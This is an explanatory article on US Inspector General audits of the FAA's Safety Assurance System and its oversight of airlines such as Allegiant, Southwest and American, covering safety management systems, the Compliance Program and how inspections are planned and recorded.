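# Inspector General audits of the FAA's Safety Assurance System for airline oversight

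## Airline safety oversight and the Inspector General's role

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the US Department of Transportation (DOT), certifies the country's airlines and checks whether they operate safely. Its inspectors plan and record those checks in the Safety Assurance System (SAS), a set of policies, procedures and software. Inspectors use it to focus on the areas of highest risk, and according to FAA's *Safety Assurance System (SAS)*, it adds no requirements for airlines beyond the existing regulations. DOT's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which is separate from the FAA, audits the agency. Since 2010 the OIG has published several reports on airline oversight, most of which examine how a single FAA office oversees a single airline.

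FAA inspectors can't watch every repair or every loaded bag, so the agency expects airlines to find and control much of their own risk. Its inspectors have to judge whether an airline does this well. Governments have begun to face a similar task with the companies that train the most capable AI models, because these companies write and apply their own safety policies.

### The airline, its FAA office and the designee

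Federal regulations classify airlines by the kind of flying they do. Companies that fly larger aircraft on mostly scheduled services are governed by Part 121 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the audits call them Part 121 carriers. At the time of DOT OIG's *FAA Needs To Improve Risk Assessment Processes for Its Air Transportation Oversight* (2010), FAA inspectors oversaw 94 of these carriers, which handled more than 90 percent of US airline passenger and cargo traffic.

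Each large airline has a certificate management office (CMO), the local FAA office that oversees it. American Airlines' overseers work from Irving, Texas, and Coraopolis, Pennsylvania, and numbered about 60 according to DOT OIG's *FAA Lacks Effective Oversight Controls To Determine Whether American Airlines Appropriately Identifies* (2021). American employed some 9,000 certificated mechanics and aircraft inspectors, about 150 for every FAA inspector. Small airlines get far smaller offices. In 2010 the auditors found that these offices had three to nine inspectors for 42 to 51 maintenance programmes, while major airlines' offices had 15 to 32 inspectors for 48 to 55. Ratios like these largely explain why the FAA has tried since 1998 to aim inspections at risk instead of spreading them evenly.

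Within a CMO, a principal inspector leads oversight of one field, such as maintenance. Much of the auditors' criticism concerns the decisions of principal inspectors, who judge whether an airline has properly explained a violation and how quickly the airline must correct the problem. In November 2018, for instance, the principal maintenance inspector for Southwest Airlines worked with senior FAA officials on a recommendation that the airline carry out immediate visual inspections of 34 second-hand aircraft, according to DOT OIG's *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines’ Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020).

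The FAA authorises private individuals, called designees, to inspect or certify on its behalf. When an airline buys a used aircraft from a foreign operator, the new owner first certifies that the aircraft is airworthy, that its maintenance records meet FAA requirements and that the work the FAA has ordered on that type of aircraft is complete. An airline, repair station or mechanic then inspects the aircraft. Finally, the FAA or a designee reviews the records and physically examines the aircraft before issuing an airworthiness certificate. The FAA told the auditors that the process normally takes three to four weeks. A different office from the CMO supervises designees, so a CMO inspector who finds a fault in a designee's work has to report it to colleagues elsewhere in the agency.

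### The safety management system rule

On 9 March 2015 the FAA issued a rule, now 14 CFR Part 5, that requires every Part 121 carrier to run a safety management system (SMS), a formal process for finding hazards, rating the risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. Airlines had until March 2018 to put one in place. The FAA wanted to align with international standards. It had also concluded that an airline could follow every regulation and still be unsafe, because regulations cannot anticipate the hazards specific to its routes, fleet and staff.

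A safety management system (SMS) has four components. Safety policy covers management's commitments and who is accountable for safety. Safety risk management is the procedure for identifying hazards, rating them and choosing controls. Safety assurance is the ongoing checking of controls in use, and safety promotion is the training and communication that keep staff aware of the other three components.

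Baggage loading illustrates how a safety management system (SMS) works. An aircraft's weight and centre of gravity affect how it flies, and a take-off or landing outside certain limits can be catastrophic. At Southwest, as DOT OIG described the process, workers counted bags by hand, recorded where they had loaded them and gave the figures to a gate agent, who typed them into a computer for transmission to the pilots. A miscount or typing error would give the pilots wrong numbers. In a working SMS, the airline's safety policy would already commit it to hearing about such errors from the people who make them. When a loader reported one, the airline's safety staff would begin safety risk management by asking why counts go wrong. They would then rate the risk by combining the severity of the possible outcome with its likelihood, and choose a control, perhaps a second count or a scanner. For safety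 assurance, they would compare recorded with actual loads on a sample of flights and return to the risk assessment if the errors persisted. Safety promotion would mean teaching loaders and gate agents the new procedure and explaining the reason for it.

In 2018 Southwest agreed with the FAA to audit 25 percent of its daily flights and to investigate every weight discrepancy above 300 pounds. The airline rated these discrepancies as low risk, and the FAA's reliance on that rating became one of the main criticisms in the Inspector General's Southwest audit.

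That complaint is based on a limit in the rule. An SMS supplements the other regulations, so an airline must still stop a violation that it rates as low risk. To let the airline continue, the FAA must grant an exemption, which requires the FAA Administrator to find that the exemption serves the public interest and provides an equivalent level of safety. The FAA also says that an SMS does not replace its regular inspections and audits.

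The FAA also treats safety culture as the basis of the arrangement. It defines safety culture as the shared values, actions and behaviour that show a commitment to safety over competing goals and demands. An airline can have all the right procedures without such a culture, which makes culture much harder to inspect than a manual.

### From penalties to the Compliance Program

In October 2015, the same year as the SMS rule, the FAA adopted a cooperative policy for responding when an airline breaks a regulation. Until then it had matched the action to the type of violation. For example, an inspector who found that a mechanic had not followed the repair instructions in an aircraft manual would probably have issued a letter of correction, which counted as enforcement. The FAA first called the new policy its Compliance Philosophy and renamed it the Compliance Program in October 2018.

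Under the Compliance Program, an inspector considers whether the airline broke the rule intentionally or recklessly, and whether it is willing and able to correct the problem. If the violation was an honest mistake and the airline cooperates, the inspector can open a compliance action, a non-punitive case that ends in an agreed correction instead of a fine. The airline has to look for the root cause, meaning the underlying reason for the violation rather than the individual's mistake, and propose a remedy that will prevent a repeat. In its guidance, the FAA instructs inspectors to work with the airline on that analysis. An airline that will not or cannot cooperate still faces civil penalties or suspension of its operations.

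DOT OIG counted 572 enforcement actions against American between 2010 and 2015, and 310 between 2015 and 2020. In the second period the FAA also opened 516 compliance actions, bringing the total to 826 cases. The fall in enforcement therefore does not show that inspectors were finding fewer problems at American, since they handled most cases in the second period through compliance actions. The figures cover only one airline and do not measure whether compliance actions work better than enforcement.

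The case for the FAA's Compliance Program is that people who expect punishment hide their mistakes, and a regulator cannot fix problems it never hears about. In 2018, as members of Congress questioned the policy, the FAA defended it in a statement reported by Skift, a travel news site, as a system that identifies risks before they become serious problems and ensures that corrective action follows. DOT OIG (2019), the report on Allegiant Air, criticized one part of the policy without asking the FAA to abandon it. The program assumes that the greatest danger comes from an operator who is unwilling or unable to comply, whatever the event or its outcome, so the FAA's guidance had no provision for inspectors to weigh how severe the outcome of a violation was. A cooperative airline with a dangerous lapse could expect much the same treatment as one with a trivial lapse. Whether that is a flaw depends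 on the purpose of an inspector's response. The airline's attitude may be the right thing to consider if the purpose is to get a fault corrected, but it is not enough if the response should also reflect how much danger passengers were in.

Voluntary disclosure is older than the Compliance Program. A compliance action usually starts with something an FAA inspector found, whereas in a voluntary disclosure the airline reports its own violation. The FAA takes no enforcement action if the airline meets certain conditions. One is that the airline must immediately end the conduct that caused the violation. Without that requirement, an airline could avoid enforcement by repeatedly disclosing the same violation. Inspectors are also supposed to follow up and make sure that the airline has investigated the cause.

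### What the OIG can and cannot do

Congress created offices of inspector general in 1978 to provide independent reviews from inside the executive branch. DOT's office produced 51 audit reports with 215 recommendations in fiscal year 2020, according to a budget request (DOT OIG, 2021). The office covers the whole department, and aviation is a modest share of its work. Four of the 22 audit reports it issued between October 2025 and March 2026 concerned the FAA.

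The airline reports are performance audits, which assess how well a government programme works. The auditors follow the government auditing standards set by the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO). These standards require enough appropriate evidence to give the findings a reasonable basis. For the Southwest audit, which ran from July 2018 to December 2019, the auditors reviewed the law and the FAA's guidance, interviewed 46 FAA oversight staff as well as designees, union officials and airline personnel, and analysed federal flight data. Other inspectors general review the OIG, and the Treasury's tax inspector general gave the OIG's audit office a "pass" in March 2025, according to DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). In the same report, the OIG itself states that the department made no attempt to interfere with its independence in the six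 months to March 2026.

The Office of Inspector General (OIG) oversees the FAA, not the airlines. It cannot fine Southwest, ground an aircraft, or order the FAA to change its guidance. Its investigators can refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, but its audits end in recommendations. An audit also does not certify that an airline is safe or unsafe. American had gone nearly two decades without a fatal accident when the OIG published its criticism of the FAA's oversight of the airline.

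After each audit, the OIG sends the FAA a draft report, the FAA responds in writing, and the OIG includes the response in the final report. In the Southwest audit, the OIG sent the draft on 12 December 2019, the FAA replied on 30 January 2020, and the OIG published the final report on 11 February. The FAA concurs, partially concurs or does not concur with each recommendation. The OIG classifies a recommendation as unresolved until the two agencies agree on the steps to address it, as resolved but open once they agree, and as closed when the FAA has taken the agreed action and supplied enough evidence of it.

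A recommendation can remain unresolved even after the FAA agrees to it. The FAA concurred with five of the seven recommendations in the American report and partially concurred with two, but the OIG counted only four as resolved. It asked the FAA for more information on the other three and told it to reconsider its planned actions, so at least one recommendation that the FAA had fully accepted was still unresolved. The OIG closes a recommendation based on evidence that the FAA took the action, so closure does not show that the action worked. On 31 March 2026, the OIG had 628 open recommendations across the department, from 182 reports going back to June 2014.

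### The main audits

The oldest report in the series concerns the Air Transportation Oversight System (ATOS), the risk-based inspection system that preceded SAS. The OIG had also criticised ATOS in 2002 and 2005, though it called the idea behind the system sound. The most recent report is on United Airlines. The OIG announced that audit in early 2024, after the FAA had increased its own oversight of the airline following a series of safety incidents (Shepardson, Reuters). The incidents included engine failures and emergency landings (AirlineGeeks, *Watchdog Faults FAA’s Oversight of United’s Maintenance Practices*). A report on SkyWest Airlines came between these two. Behm (2026) cited it alongside the United report in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, his testimony to a House subcommittee as acting head of the OIG.

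| Audit | Date and report number | What prompted it | What the auditors examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOS | 16 December 2010, AV-2011-026 | Safety lapses at Southwest in 2008, then requests from Senate and House committees | The inspection system itself, at the FAA offices for eight major airlines and at 12 smaller offices |
| Allegiant | 17 December 2019, AV2020013 | Requests from members of Congress; engine shutdowns in flight, aborted take-offs and unscheduled landings | How the FAA handled maintenance problems at the airline |
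| Southwest | 11 February 2020, AV2020019 | A hotline complaint in early 2018; an engine failure in April 2018 that killed a passenger | FAA oversight of the airline's systems for managing risk |
| American | 20 October 2021, AV2022004 | A congressional request; allegations that mechanics had to take shortcuts in repairs | Root causes of maintenance violations, and oversight of the airline's SMS |
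| SkyWest | 28 July 2025, AV2025038 | Weaknesses that the OIG had found at other airlines | How the FAA dealt with the airline's maintenance violations |
| United | 18 February 2026, AV2026014 | A series of safety incidents | FAA oversight of the airline's maintenance |

Every audit after the first looks at the oversight of a single airline, though this was not the original plan. In June 2017 the OIG announced an industry-wide review of maintenance oversight. Hampton (2018), the official in charge of aviation audits, explained in *Review of FAA Oversight of Air Carrier Maintenance Programs* why his team narrowed it to Allegiant and American. The auditors had visited two airlines and found that relations and information-sharing with FAA offices varied significantly between airlines, and that fleets and operations differed too. Complaints to the FAA's hotline about two airlines also supported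 narrowing the review, and in April 2018 four more letters about Allegiant arrived from Congress. American's spokesman told reporters that the airline was "shocked" to be included.

The OIG chose which airlines to audit largely in response to problems or complaints. That is a sensible use of a small audit staff, but it means the reports can't show how common a given weakness is among the FAA's other airline offices. The closest the OIG came to a general statement was a January 2022 memorandum on the themes its maintenance audits had in common. Behm's summary of the recurring issues lists inspectors' difficulty in identifying and addressing systemic hazards.

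DOT OIG also seems not to have published an audit of SAS as a whole comparable to its 2010 report on ATOS. The Southwest report does not discuss SAS by name. The American report briefly describes the system and criticizes one of its checklists. DOT OIG's one finding about SAS at SkyWest was that the options inspectors have for documenting their surveillance do not fully match FAA guidance. The closest look at the system's design was a 2016 review by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO examined SAS as the FAA used it for repair stations, the businesses that maintain aircraft for airlines and other owners. It judged that the design fully met three of the five principles the FAA had named as key to safety assurance and partially met the other two, on data collection and management review. It also found that the FAA had no process, with goals and performance measures, for determining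 whether SAS was effective.

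## How the Safety Assurance System plans, records and acts on inspections

An inspection under SAS goes through five modules: System Configuration, Planning, Resource Management, Data Collection, and Analysis, Assessment and Action. According to FAA's *Air Carrier Oversight*, the principal inspector decides what belongs in the airline's profile, what to inspect and what to do about the findings. A frontline manager, the first-level supervisor in the FAA office, assigns the staff, and aviation safety inspectors collect the data.

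The following example uses the FAA's steps and tools, but the airline, its faults and the inspectors' findings are invented. The airline has 60 aircraft, and over one summer the engines on its oldest aircraft type begin to shut down in flight more often.

### The airline's profile and its questions

System Configuration happens when an airline first applies for a certificate, and again whenever it asks to change the scope of its operation. The principal inspector reviews the request and draws up a Certificate Holder Operating Profile. According to FAA's *SAS Acronyms and Definitions* (2022), the profile is based on an FAA database, the inspector's answers to a set of questions, and the airline's operations specifications, a binding contract with the FAA on how the airline will operate. The profile covers details such as fleet type, fleet size, route structure and whether the airline flies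 abroad.

The output is a set of data collection tools (DCTs), the checklists inspectors later fill in. The software filters out questions that don't apply, so an airline that flies only domestic routes should not get questions about international ones. The remaining questions fall under six systems, such as Flight Operations and Technical Operations, each divided into subsystems and then elements. Aircraft maintenance belongs to Technical Operations, so the invented airline's engine trouble would come up there. The faults don't change the airline's profile, because its fleet and routes are the same as before.

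Some of these checklists are for design assessments, in which inspectors examine whether an airline's process, as designed, would comply with the regulations and control the hazard if everyone followed it. Others are for performance assessments, in which inspectors check whether staff follow the procedures and get the intended result. Under ATOS, the system before SAS, inspectors did design assessments mostly by reading manuals, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Needs To Improve Risk Assessment Processes* (2010). The auditors considered design assessments the most important part of ATOS because they saw safety as the outcome of a properly designed system.

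At the invented airline, an inspector doing a design assessment would read the engine-monitoring procedure to see who compares the oil readings, how often, and what reading requires removing an engine from service. For a performance assessment, the inspector would go to the hangar and check the records of a sample of engines to see whether anyone had made the comparison. A good procedure that nobody follows passes the design assessment but fails the performance assessment. The reverse can also happen, because mechanics may follow a poor procedure exactly and have no failures for years.

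The questions rest on six safety attributes, the qualities that the FAA expects in a well-designed process.

| Safety attribute | What the FAA means by it | Invented question about engine monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | An identifiable, qualified person who can set up and change the process | Who may change the limits for oil readings? |
| Responsibility | An identifiable, qualified person who is accountable for the quality of the process | Who answers for it if nobody compares the readings? |
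| Procedures | The written or unwritten methods for carrying out the process | What does a mechanic do after an abnormal reading? |
| Controls | Checks and restraints built into the process | What keeps an engine above the limit from flying again? |
| Process measures | Ways to validate the process and find problems in it | Does the airline check whether its readings predicted past shutdowns? |
| Interfaces | Interactions with other processes that the airline has to manage | How do pilots' reports of engine trouble reach the engine shop? |

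An airline can easily separate responsibility from authority. For example, a shop manager may be accountable for engine monitoring but have no power to change a limit he knows is wrong.

### Choosing what to inspect, and who inspects it

The principal inspector plans assessments with two tools. They use the Certificate Holder Assessment Tool (CHAT) to select risk indicators, which are conditions that may create hazards in the airline's systems. They use the Comprehensive Assessment Plan (CAP), a two-year schedule, to set the order and due dates of assessments and record the reason for any change. After hearing about the shutdowns at the invented airline, the principal inspector selects an indicator and moves the engine assessment from next spring to this month, giving the number of shutdowns as the reason. They could also request a custom DCT, a checklist used outside the normal schedule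 for an immediate concern.

All of this depends on the principal inspector noticing the shutdowns and judging that they matter. The OIG has found more than once that inspectors lacked risk data or did not use the data they had.

CHAT and the CAP set priorities within one airline. To set priorities among airlines, the FAA launched the Interim Certificate Holder Priority Index in January 2019, according to a report to Congress by FAA (2021). The index combines four kinds of information:

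- the airline's safety history, such as accidents, incidents and enforcement cases
- negative results from earlier SAS assessments
- the risk indicators that principal inspectors selected in CHAT
- uncertainty, which covers a lack of recent surveillance, changes of principal inspector and the age of the certificate

The assessment results and CHAT indicators are inspectors' earlier judgments, so an airline could rank lower than it should if its office has overlooked a problem. The uncertainty component presumably offsets some of this, because it counts against an airline that inspectors have not examined lately. The new index replaced three older tools that the FAA said had become "obsolete and unusable" for ranking airlines once SAS was in place. The agency thus seems to have had no working index for comparing airlines for some years after it began planning inspections with SAS.

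Once the plan exists, the frontline manager assigns inspectors to it in the Resource Management module. The manager is supposed to do this continuously, so that available staff always go to the highest priorities in the CAP. If the invented airline's office has two inspectors who know the engine type and one is on leave, the manager gives the engine assessment to the other and leaves a lower-priority assessment without an inspector. How far the office gets through the principal inspector's priorities depends on which staff are available.

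### Recording and checking the answers

In the Data Collection module, an inspector carries out the assessment and enters the answers in SAS. Besides the planned design and performance checklists, inspectors record random ramp inspections of parked aircraft and en route inspections. A technical section in the office that runs SAS creates the national, divisional and custom data collection tools (DCTs) at the direction of the FAA's Safety Standards Office, according to FAA's *Safety Management, Analytics & System Integration Division*. An inspector at one airline's office therefore works largely from questions that someone else wrote for many airlines and the software narrowed down.

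The FAA wanted inspectors' answers to be more informative. Volpe Center's *FAA Releases New Generation of Safety Software* (2014), an article by the Transportation Department research centre that helped build SAS, contrasts a standard 35-question form with questionnaires that inspectors can focus on the areas needing most attention. Inspectors can also answer on a descriptive scale instead of with a plain "yes" or "no". This is the developers' own account, and it includes no measure of whether the answers improved.

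The airline can see its own DCTs through a web portal, so it can ask itself the same questions and fix what it finds before an inspector arrives. A planned assessment therefore probably holds few surprises for the airline, which makes the random inspections more valuable.

The data then goes through three quality checks. Inspectors are responsible for submitting complete and accurate records that meet the FAA's data quality guidelines, the software validates the entries, and a data quality reviewer examines them for the team that oversees the airline. These checks can catch an empty field or a vague comment, but they are less likely to reveal that an inspector who filled in every field properly looked at the wrong engines.

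The inspector at the hypothetical airline samples 20 engines and finds that mechanics wrote down the oil readings every time. Nobody compared one reading with the next, and the manual doesn't assign anyone to do so. The inspector records both facts and sends the record to the principal inspector.

### Turning findings into action

In the last module, Analysis, Assessment and Action, the principal inspector weighs the new data with other information, such as the element's history, and gives the element a score from 1 to 4. "Affirmed" means that the FAA accepts the design of a process or its performance. The scores in the table come from national teams of inspectors, who work independently of the local office and aim to evaluate each airline at least once every five years. The FAA did 11 of these evaluations in fiscal year 2019, including one of Southwest.

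| Score | Conclusion | Action | Design elements (47) | Performance elements (218) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, green | Affirmed, no issues | None | 9 (19%) | 44 (20%) |
| 2, yellow | Affirmed, minor issues that break no regulation | Required | 8 (17%) | 44 (20%) |
| 3, yellow | Affirmed, regulatory issues that are not systemic | Required | 19 (40%) | 109 (50%) |
| 4, red | Not affirmed, regulatory or systemic issues | Required | 11 (23%) | 21 (10%) |

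The teams found something to correct in about four out of five elements. They declined to affirm 23 percent of the designs and 10 percent of the performances. The design figure is based on only 47 elements, and the teams may have picked the ones they had doubts about. Half of the performance elements scored 3, which means the teams affirmed them even though they recorded a regulatory issue. Whether such an issue gets a 3 or a 4 depends largely on whether the inspector considers it systemic. The FAA defines "systemic" as affecting one or more systems "in a similar manner and magnitude", which leaves a good deal to judgment.

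The FAA must act on a score of 2, 3 or 4. In its report to Congress, the agency listed possible responses to the national evaluations, roughly from most to least serious: an enforcement investigation, a custom DCT, extra assessments, and formal notice to the airline. The 11 evaluations led to five enforcement investigations and 25 custom DCTs. The FAA said the national teams helped to identify issues that were difficult to recognise at the local office, which supports the use of these evaluations but also suggests that the ordinary cycle can miss such issues.

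The principal inspector at the invented airline scores the design of engine monitoring as 4 because the gap in the manual affects every engine. The airline did not break the rules on purpose and wants to fix the problem, so the principal inspector opens a compliance action and logs it in the Action Item Tracking Tool, SAS's record of open issues. The airline assigns an engineer to compare readings and sets a limit. Because the improved manual alone would not show whether the fix works in practice, the principal inspector also adds a performance assessment to the CAP for six months later, to check whether the engineer does the work and whether the shutdowns become rarer.

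A principal inspector who suspects a new kind of hazard, such as a redesigned part that other airlines also use, can report it to National Safety Analysis, a part of SAS in which analysts and technical experts review these reports. The FAA defines a new hazard as one that current regulations don't control or that did not exist before. Its analysts reviewed about 360 suspected cases in fiscal year 2018, one of which concerned airlines with overseas operations that the FAA does not directly observe.

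### From fixed quotas to ATOS

The FAA began ranking inspections by risk fairly late. From 1985 its main programme was the National Work Program Guidelines (NPG), in which a headquarters committee set a minimum number of required inspections for each airline every year. Inspectors added others based on what they knew about the airline. During the 1990s GAO found that routine inspections were poor at identifying serious safety problems and that the FAA often failed to make sure that airlines had corrected faults. The FAA also had no way to estimate which airlines or operations carried the most risk.

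After a ValuJet airliner crashed in 1996, an FAA task force recommended more systematic surveillance aimed at identified risks. In response, the FAA introduced ATOS in 1998 at the ten largest passenger airlines. It intended to extend ATOS to all the others but lacked the resources. In the meantime, it created the Surveillance and Evaluation Program (SEP), in which teams of inspectors met to discuss an airline's risks and added inspections to the NPG list. By June 2005 the FAA was using ATOS for 15 airlines and SEP for another 112.

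GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2005) found that 77 percent of the inspections the FAA required at the 25 largest airlines outside ATOS in fiscal years 2002 to 2004 came from the NPG list, and the rest from SEP's risk assessments. Much of this was due to FAA guidance, which required inspectors to finish every required NPG inspection by the end of the year but let them move SEP inspections to the next one. Inspectors could replace an NPG inspection with one that addressed a greater risk, but few did, partly because field offices thought the guidance discouraged it.

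GAO's 77 percent figure covers only the required inspections. By the FAA's count, required NPG inspections made up only 12 percent of all inspections performed in a year, and the agency argued that the NPG inspections inspectors planned themselves also reflected risk. This is a fair objection to reading the figure as a share of total effort, but it doesn't answer GAO's main complaint that, under the rules, inspectors who ran short of time had to complete the quota and could postpone risk-based work.

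### The 2005 and 2010 audits

The FAA did not complete many of its planned inspections of airlines already under ATOS. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Safety Oversight of an Air Carrier Industry in Transition* (2005) covered five large "network" airlines, which route passengers through hubs, and five growing low-cost airlines. The network airlines were losing money, and between 2001 and 2003 they cut 12,873 mechanics and closed 42 maintenance facilities. In fiscal year 2003, the FAA offices overseeing them planned 3,541 inspections and did not complete 938 (26 percent). The share not completed ranged from 15 percent at US Airways to 42 percent at United.

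Of the 938 missed inspections, 516 (55 percent) were in areas where inspectors had already identified risks. The OIG's summary table does not give the share of all planned inspections that fell in such areas, so the figure can't show that offices neglected risky areas more than safe ones, but it does show that ATOS did not put risky areas first. Missed inspections had practical consequences at one financially distressed airline, where the FAA office had flagged the qualifications of repair staff as a potential risk but did not complete its inspections of them. Mechanics and inspectors at two major facilities kept working for at least ten months on parts they were not qualified to repair or inspect before the FAA found out.

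The auditors also found that inspectors for three of the five network airlines and two of the low-cost airlines were reluctant to identify risks, because recording a risk led to more inspections than they could complete in a year. This is arguably the most damaging finding in the report, because it affects the data that everything else depends on. A low number of recorded risks could mean that an airline was safe or that its inspectors were too busy to take on more inspections. One low-cost airline increased its flights by 59 percent while cutting its mechanics by 14 percent, and its FAA office did not identify either change as a risk. The FAA disputed some of the report's conclusions but generally agreed to carry out the recommendations.

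The FAA finished moving its remaining Part 121 offices to ATOS at the end of 2007, and the OIG reviewed how 20 offices were using the system in its 2010 audit. ATOS required a design assessment of each maintenance programme every five years. It also required performance assessments every 6, 12 or 36 months, depending on how likely a failure in that programme was to make an aircraft unsafe. The offices for eight major airlines missed the deadlines for 207 design assessments between 2002 and 2009. Those offices and 12 others for smaller airlines also missed the deadlines for 576 performance assessments in later, shorter periods. Some principal inspectors said they had thought the five-year interval was a suggestion, but the delays continued after the FAA clarified its guidance in 2007.

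FAA headquarters replied that completing every scheduled inspection was neither practical nor desirable in a risk-based system, and that local managers should put quality and high-risk work first. This is right in principle, since a system that never postponed an inspection would amount to a quota. But 180 of the 340 late performance assessments at the major airlines covered programmes in the most critical category, and the offices had also postponed some inspections where they had recorded increased risk.

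The way ATOS calculated priorities contributed to this. Every maintenance programme started with a baseline score of 84, 56 or 28 for high, medium or low criticality, and inspectors' findings raised the score. At one airline the score for the general maintenance manual rose from 28 to 53, an increase of 89 percent, but the programme ranked only 35th. Cargo handling ranked tenth with a baseline of 84 and no increase. The OIG recommended ranking programmes by the percentage increase in risk, which would have moved the manual to first place.

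Because that remedy uses a percentage, it exaggerates small changes in programmes that start with a low score, just as the ATOS formula hid large ones. On the same airline's figures, it would have ranked a low-criticality reporting programme whose score went from 28 to 33 above maintenance control, a high-criticality programme whose score went from 84 to 96. The FAA rejected the redesign as unwarranted because principal inspectors could already adjust priorities by hand. The OIG answered that manual adjustment was neither automated nor objective.

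ATOS worked poorly for small airlines. Inspectors who oversaw a Caribbean seaplane operator found no suitable place in the checklists for saltwater corrosion, and those who oversaw airlines with one or two aircraft had too little data for a "data-driven" system. The FAA had also trained some inspectors up to six years before they first used ATOS. Nearly 70 percent of those who had waited three years or more told the auditors that they could not recall the concepts well enough to apply them to the checklist questions.

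### What SAS was meant to fix

In its reply to the 2010 audit, the FAA said it was already developing SAS using lessons from ATOS and planned to introduce it in 2013. SAS would have better methods for identifying hazards and checking that the controls on them worked. The Volpe Center reported in June 2014 that the FAA had "recently released" the software, which seems inconsistent with the FAA's own date of 2016 for the roll-out.

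The 2014 and 2016 dates probably describe different events. Programming began in 2006, and a second phase, started in 2010, added airlines, smaller commercial operators and repair stations. The 2014 article fits the release of software for that group. The FAA's 2016 date refers to a standard system across several of its offices. A third phase began the same year to add flight schools, training centres and maintenance schools. SAS now covers more than 8,800 certificates. The FAA lists ATOS as the first item in the development of SAS, so it evidently regards SAS as a continuation of ATOS.

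Several SAS features correspond to complaints about ATOS, although the FAA has not published a point-by-point match. Profiles and filtered questions address ATOS's poor fit with small airlines. Inspectors had found it hard to change their plans during the year, and SAS lets them adjust a plan and record the reasons. Graded answers should capture findings that a broad yes-or-no question would miss.

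Inspectors' reluctance to record risks is harder to fix with software, because a principal inspector who selects a risk indicator in CHAT may still create work for an overstretched office. The 2019 priority index could change that incentive, since the indicators count towards an airline's ranking and the FAA uses the index to allocate resources among airlines. Inspectors will have a reason to report their concerns if a higher ranking brings their office more staff. Otherwise, the index will be based on the same kind of cautious entries that the OIG found in 2005.

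## The data inspectors have for finding risk

A risk-based inspection plan can respond only to problems that appear in the data. Inspectors have the risk indicators that principal inspectors select, earlier inspection results, airlines' reports of mechanical faults, and airlines' disclosures of their own violations. An airline's safety management system (SMS) adds records of hazards and their risk ratings.

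| Source | Who creates the record | How a risk can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier inspection results | FAA inspectors | The office postpones the inspection, or the inspector's comments are vague |
| Service difficulty reports | The airline, after a mechanical failure or defect | The airline does not report the fault |
| Voluntary disclosures | The airline | The airline has not found the violation, or keeps quiet about it |
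| Risk indicators | The principal inspector | The inspector knows of the risk but does not enter it |
| SMS records | The airline | Inspectors do not ask for the records, or cannot study them properly |
| Data that airlines share with each other | Airlines and their employees | Inspectors cannot see the confidential part |

The priority index that the FAA described to Congress in 2021 draws on several of these sources, so it can't make up for information that nobody recorded.

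Inspectors have many sources of data. The FAA's regional operations centres receive about 3,200 reports of safety events a month, and the Safety Performance Analysis System (SPAS) gives inspectors access to more than two dozen databases. The agency's analysts also average assessment scores across similar airlines so that managers can see where an airline is getting worse. In late fiscal year 2017, staff who reviewed the daily event reports noticed a growing number of near collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. The FAA combined those reports with drone pilots' exam results and used both to direct its surveillance of drone flights. It gave Congress no figures on whether near collisions then declined.

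The same report to Congress contains a sample review of one unnamed airline. Analysts saw few obvious trends except an increase in events from March 2016, which they considered a concern. They also noted a lack of remarks on how the airline was following up each event and whether its remedies were working. Without such remarks, an office cannot tell whether anyone is dealing with the increase.

### Engine shutdowns at Allegiant

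The clearest case of missing records involves Allegiant Air, which carried about 14 million passengers in 2018. DOT OIG found that since 2011 FAA inspectors had not consistently documented the risks associated with 36 in-flight engine shutdowns on the airline's MD-80s, which are older twin-engine jets. An MD-80 can normally keep flying on one engine but has to land soon. Between 2014 and 2018 such shutdowns forced 21 Allegiant aircraft to turn back or divert, according to passages of the audit report quoted in Aviation Maintenance Magazine.

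FAA guidance requires inspectors who identify an area of increased risk to document how they are changing their oversight. The auditors concluded that the inspectors overseeing Allegiant had not followed that guidance.

An event changes the inspection plan only if the principal inspector acts on it. If an engine shuts down, the crew diverts and the inspector records no added risk, the inspection dates stay the same and the frontline manager has no reason to send anyone to look at engines sooner. When a second engine shuts down months later, nothing in the plan connects it with the first, and a principal inspector who has since taken over the job may well treat it as an isolated fault.

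The shutdowns go back to 2011, when the FAA still used ATOS, so the weakness is older than SAS. The 2019 priority index offers some protection, since it counts incidents in an airline's safety history whether or not the principal inspector has selected an indicator. But the index ranks whole airlines, so a high ranking might bring Allegiant's office more inspectors without identifying the engines as the place to start.

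In September 2013, FAA inspectors found deficiencies in Allegiant's maintenance programmes, and the agency said it would bar the airline from adding routes or buying aircraft until it corrected them, according to records described in the Tampa Bay Times' *When Allegiant Air’s planes started failing more and more*. The auditors found that the FAA knew about problems but did not record them in a form that would change the plan.

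Some inspectors may have paid extra attention to the engines without recording it, although nobody could then check this and their successors could not build on it. The count of 36 shutdowns also does not show that Allegiant's engines were unusually unreliable, because it comes without the number of flights or a comparison with other MD-80 operators. The criticism of the FAA still holds, because inspectors need to document a run of shutdowns to find out whether it is unusual.

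The FAA agreed with eight of the nine recommendations and partly agreed with the other. Allegiant said that safety was at the heart of its operation and that it would "vehemently dispute" any suggestion otherwise, according to ch-aviation's *DOT directs FAA to tighten Allegiant Air oversight*. TravelMole's *FAA ordered to boost oversight of Allegiant Air* (2019) reported that the airline had by then replaced its MD-80s with Airbus jets. The audit therefore came too late to affect how the FAA inspected the MD-80s.

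### How airlines pool their safety data

Each CMO oversees one airline, so even a careful office can miss a pattern across airlines. If the same fault appears once at each of ten airlines, each office sees only one event. The FAA set up the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) system in 2007 to find such patterns.

ASIAS holds public data, such as accident records and service difficulty reports, and confidential data that airlines contribute voluntarily. The confidential data come mainly from two programmes. In the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), airline employees report safety violations, including their own, without fear of legal or disciplinary reprisal. In Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), airlines collect data from their aircraft's recorders, which can show, for example, how often crews on a given approach get a warning that they are too close to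 the ground.

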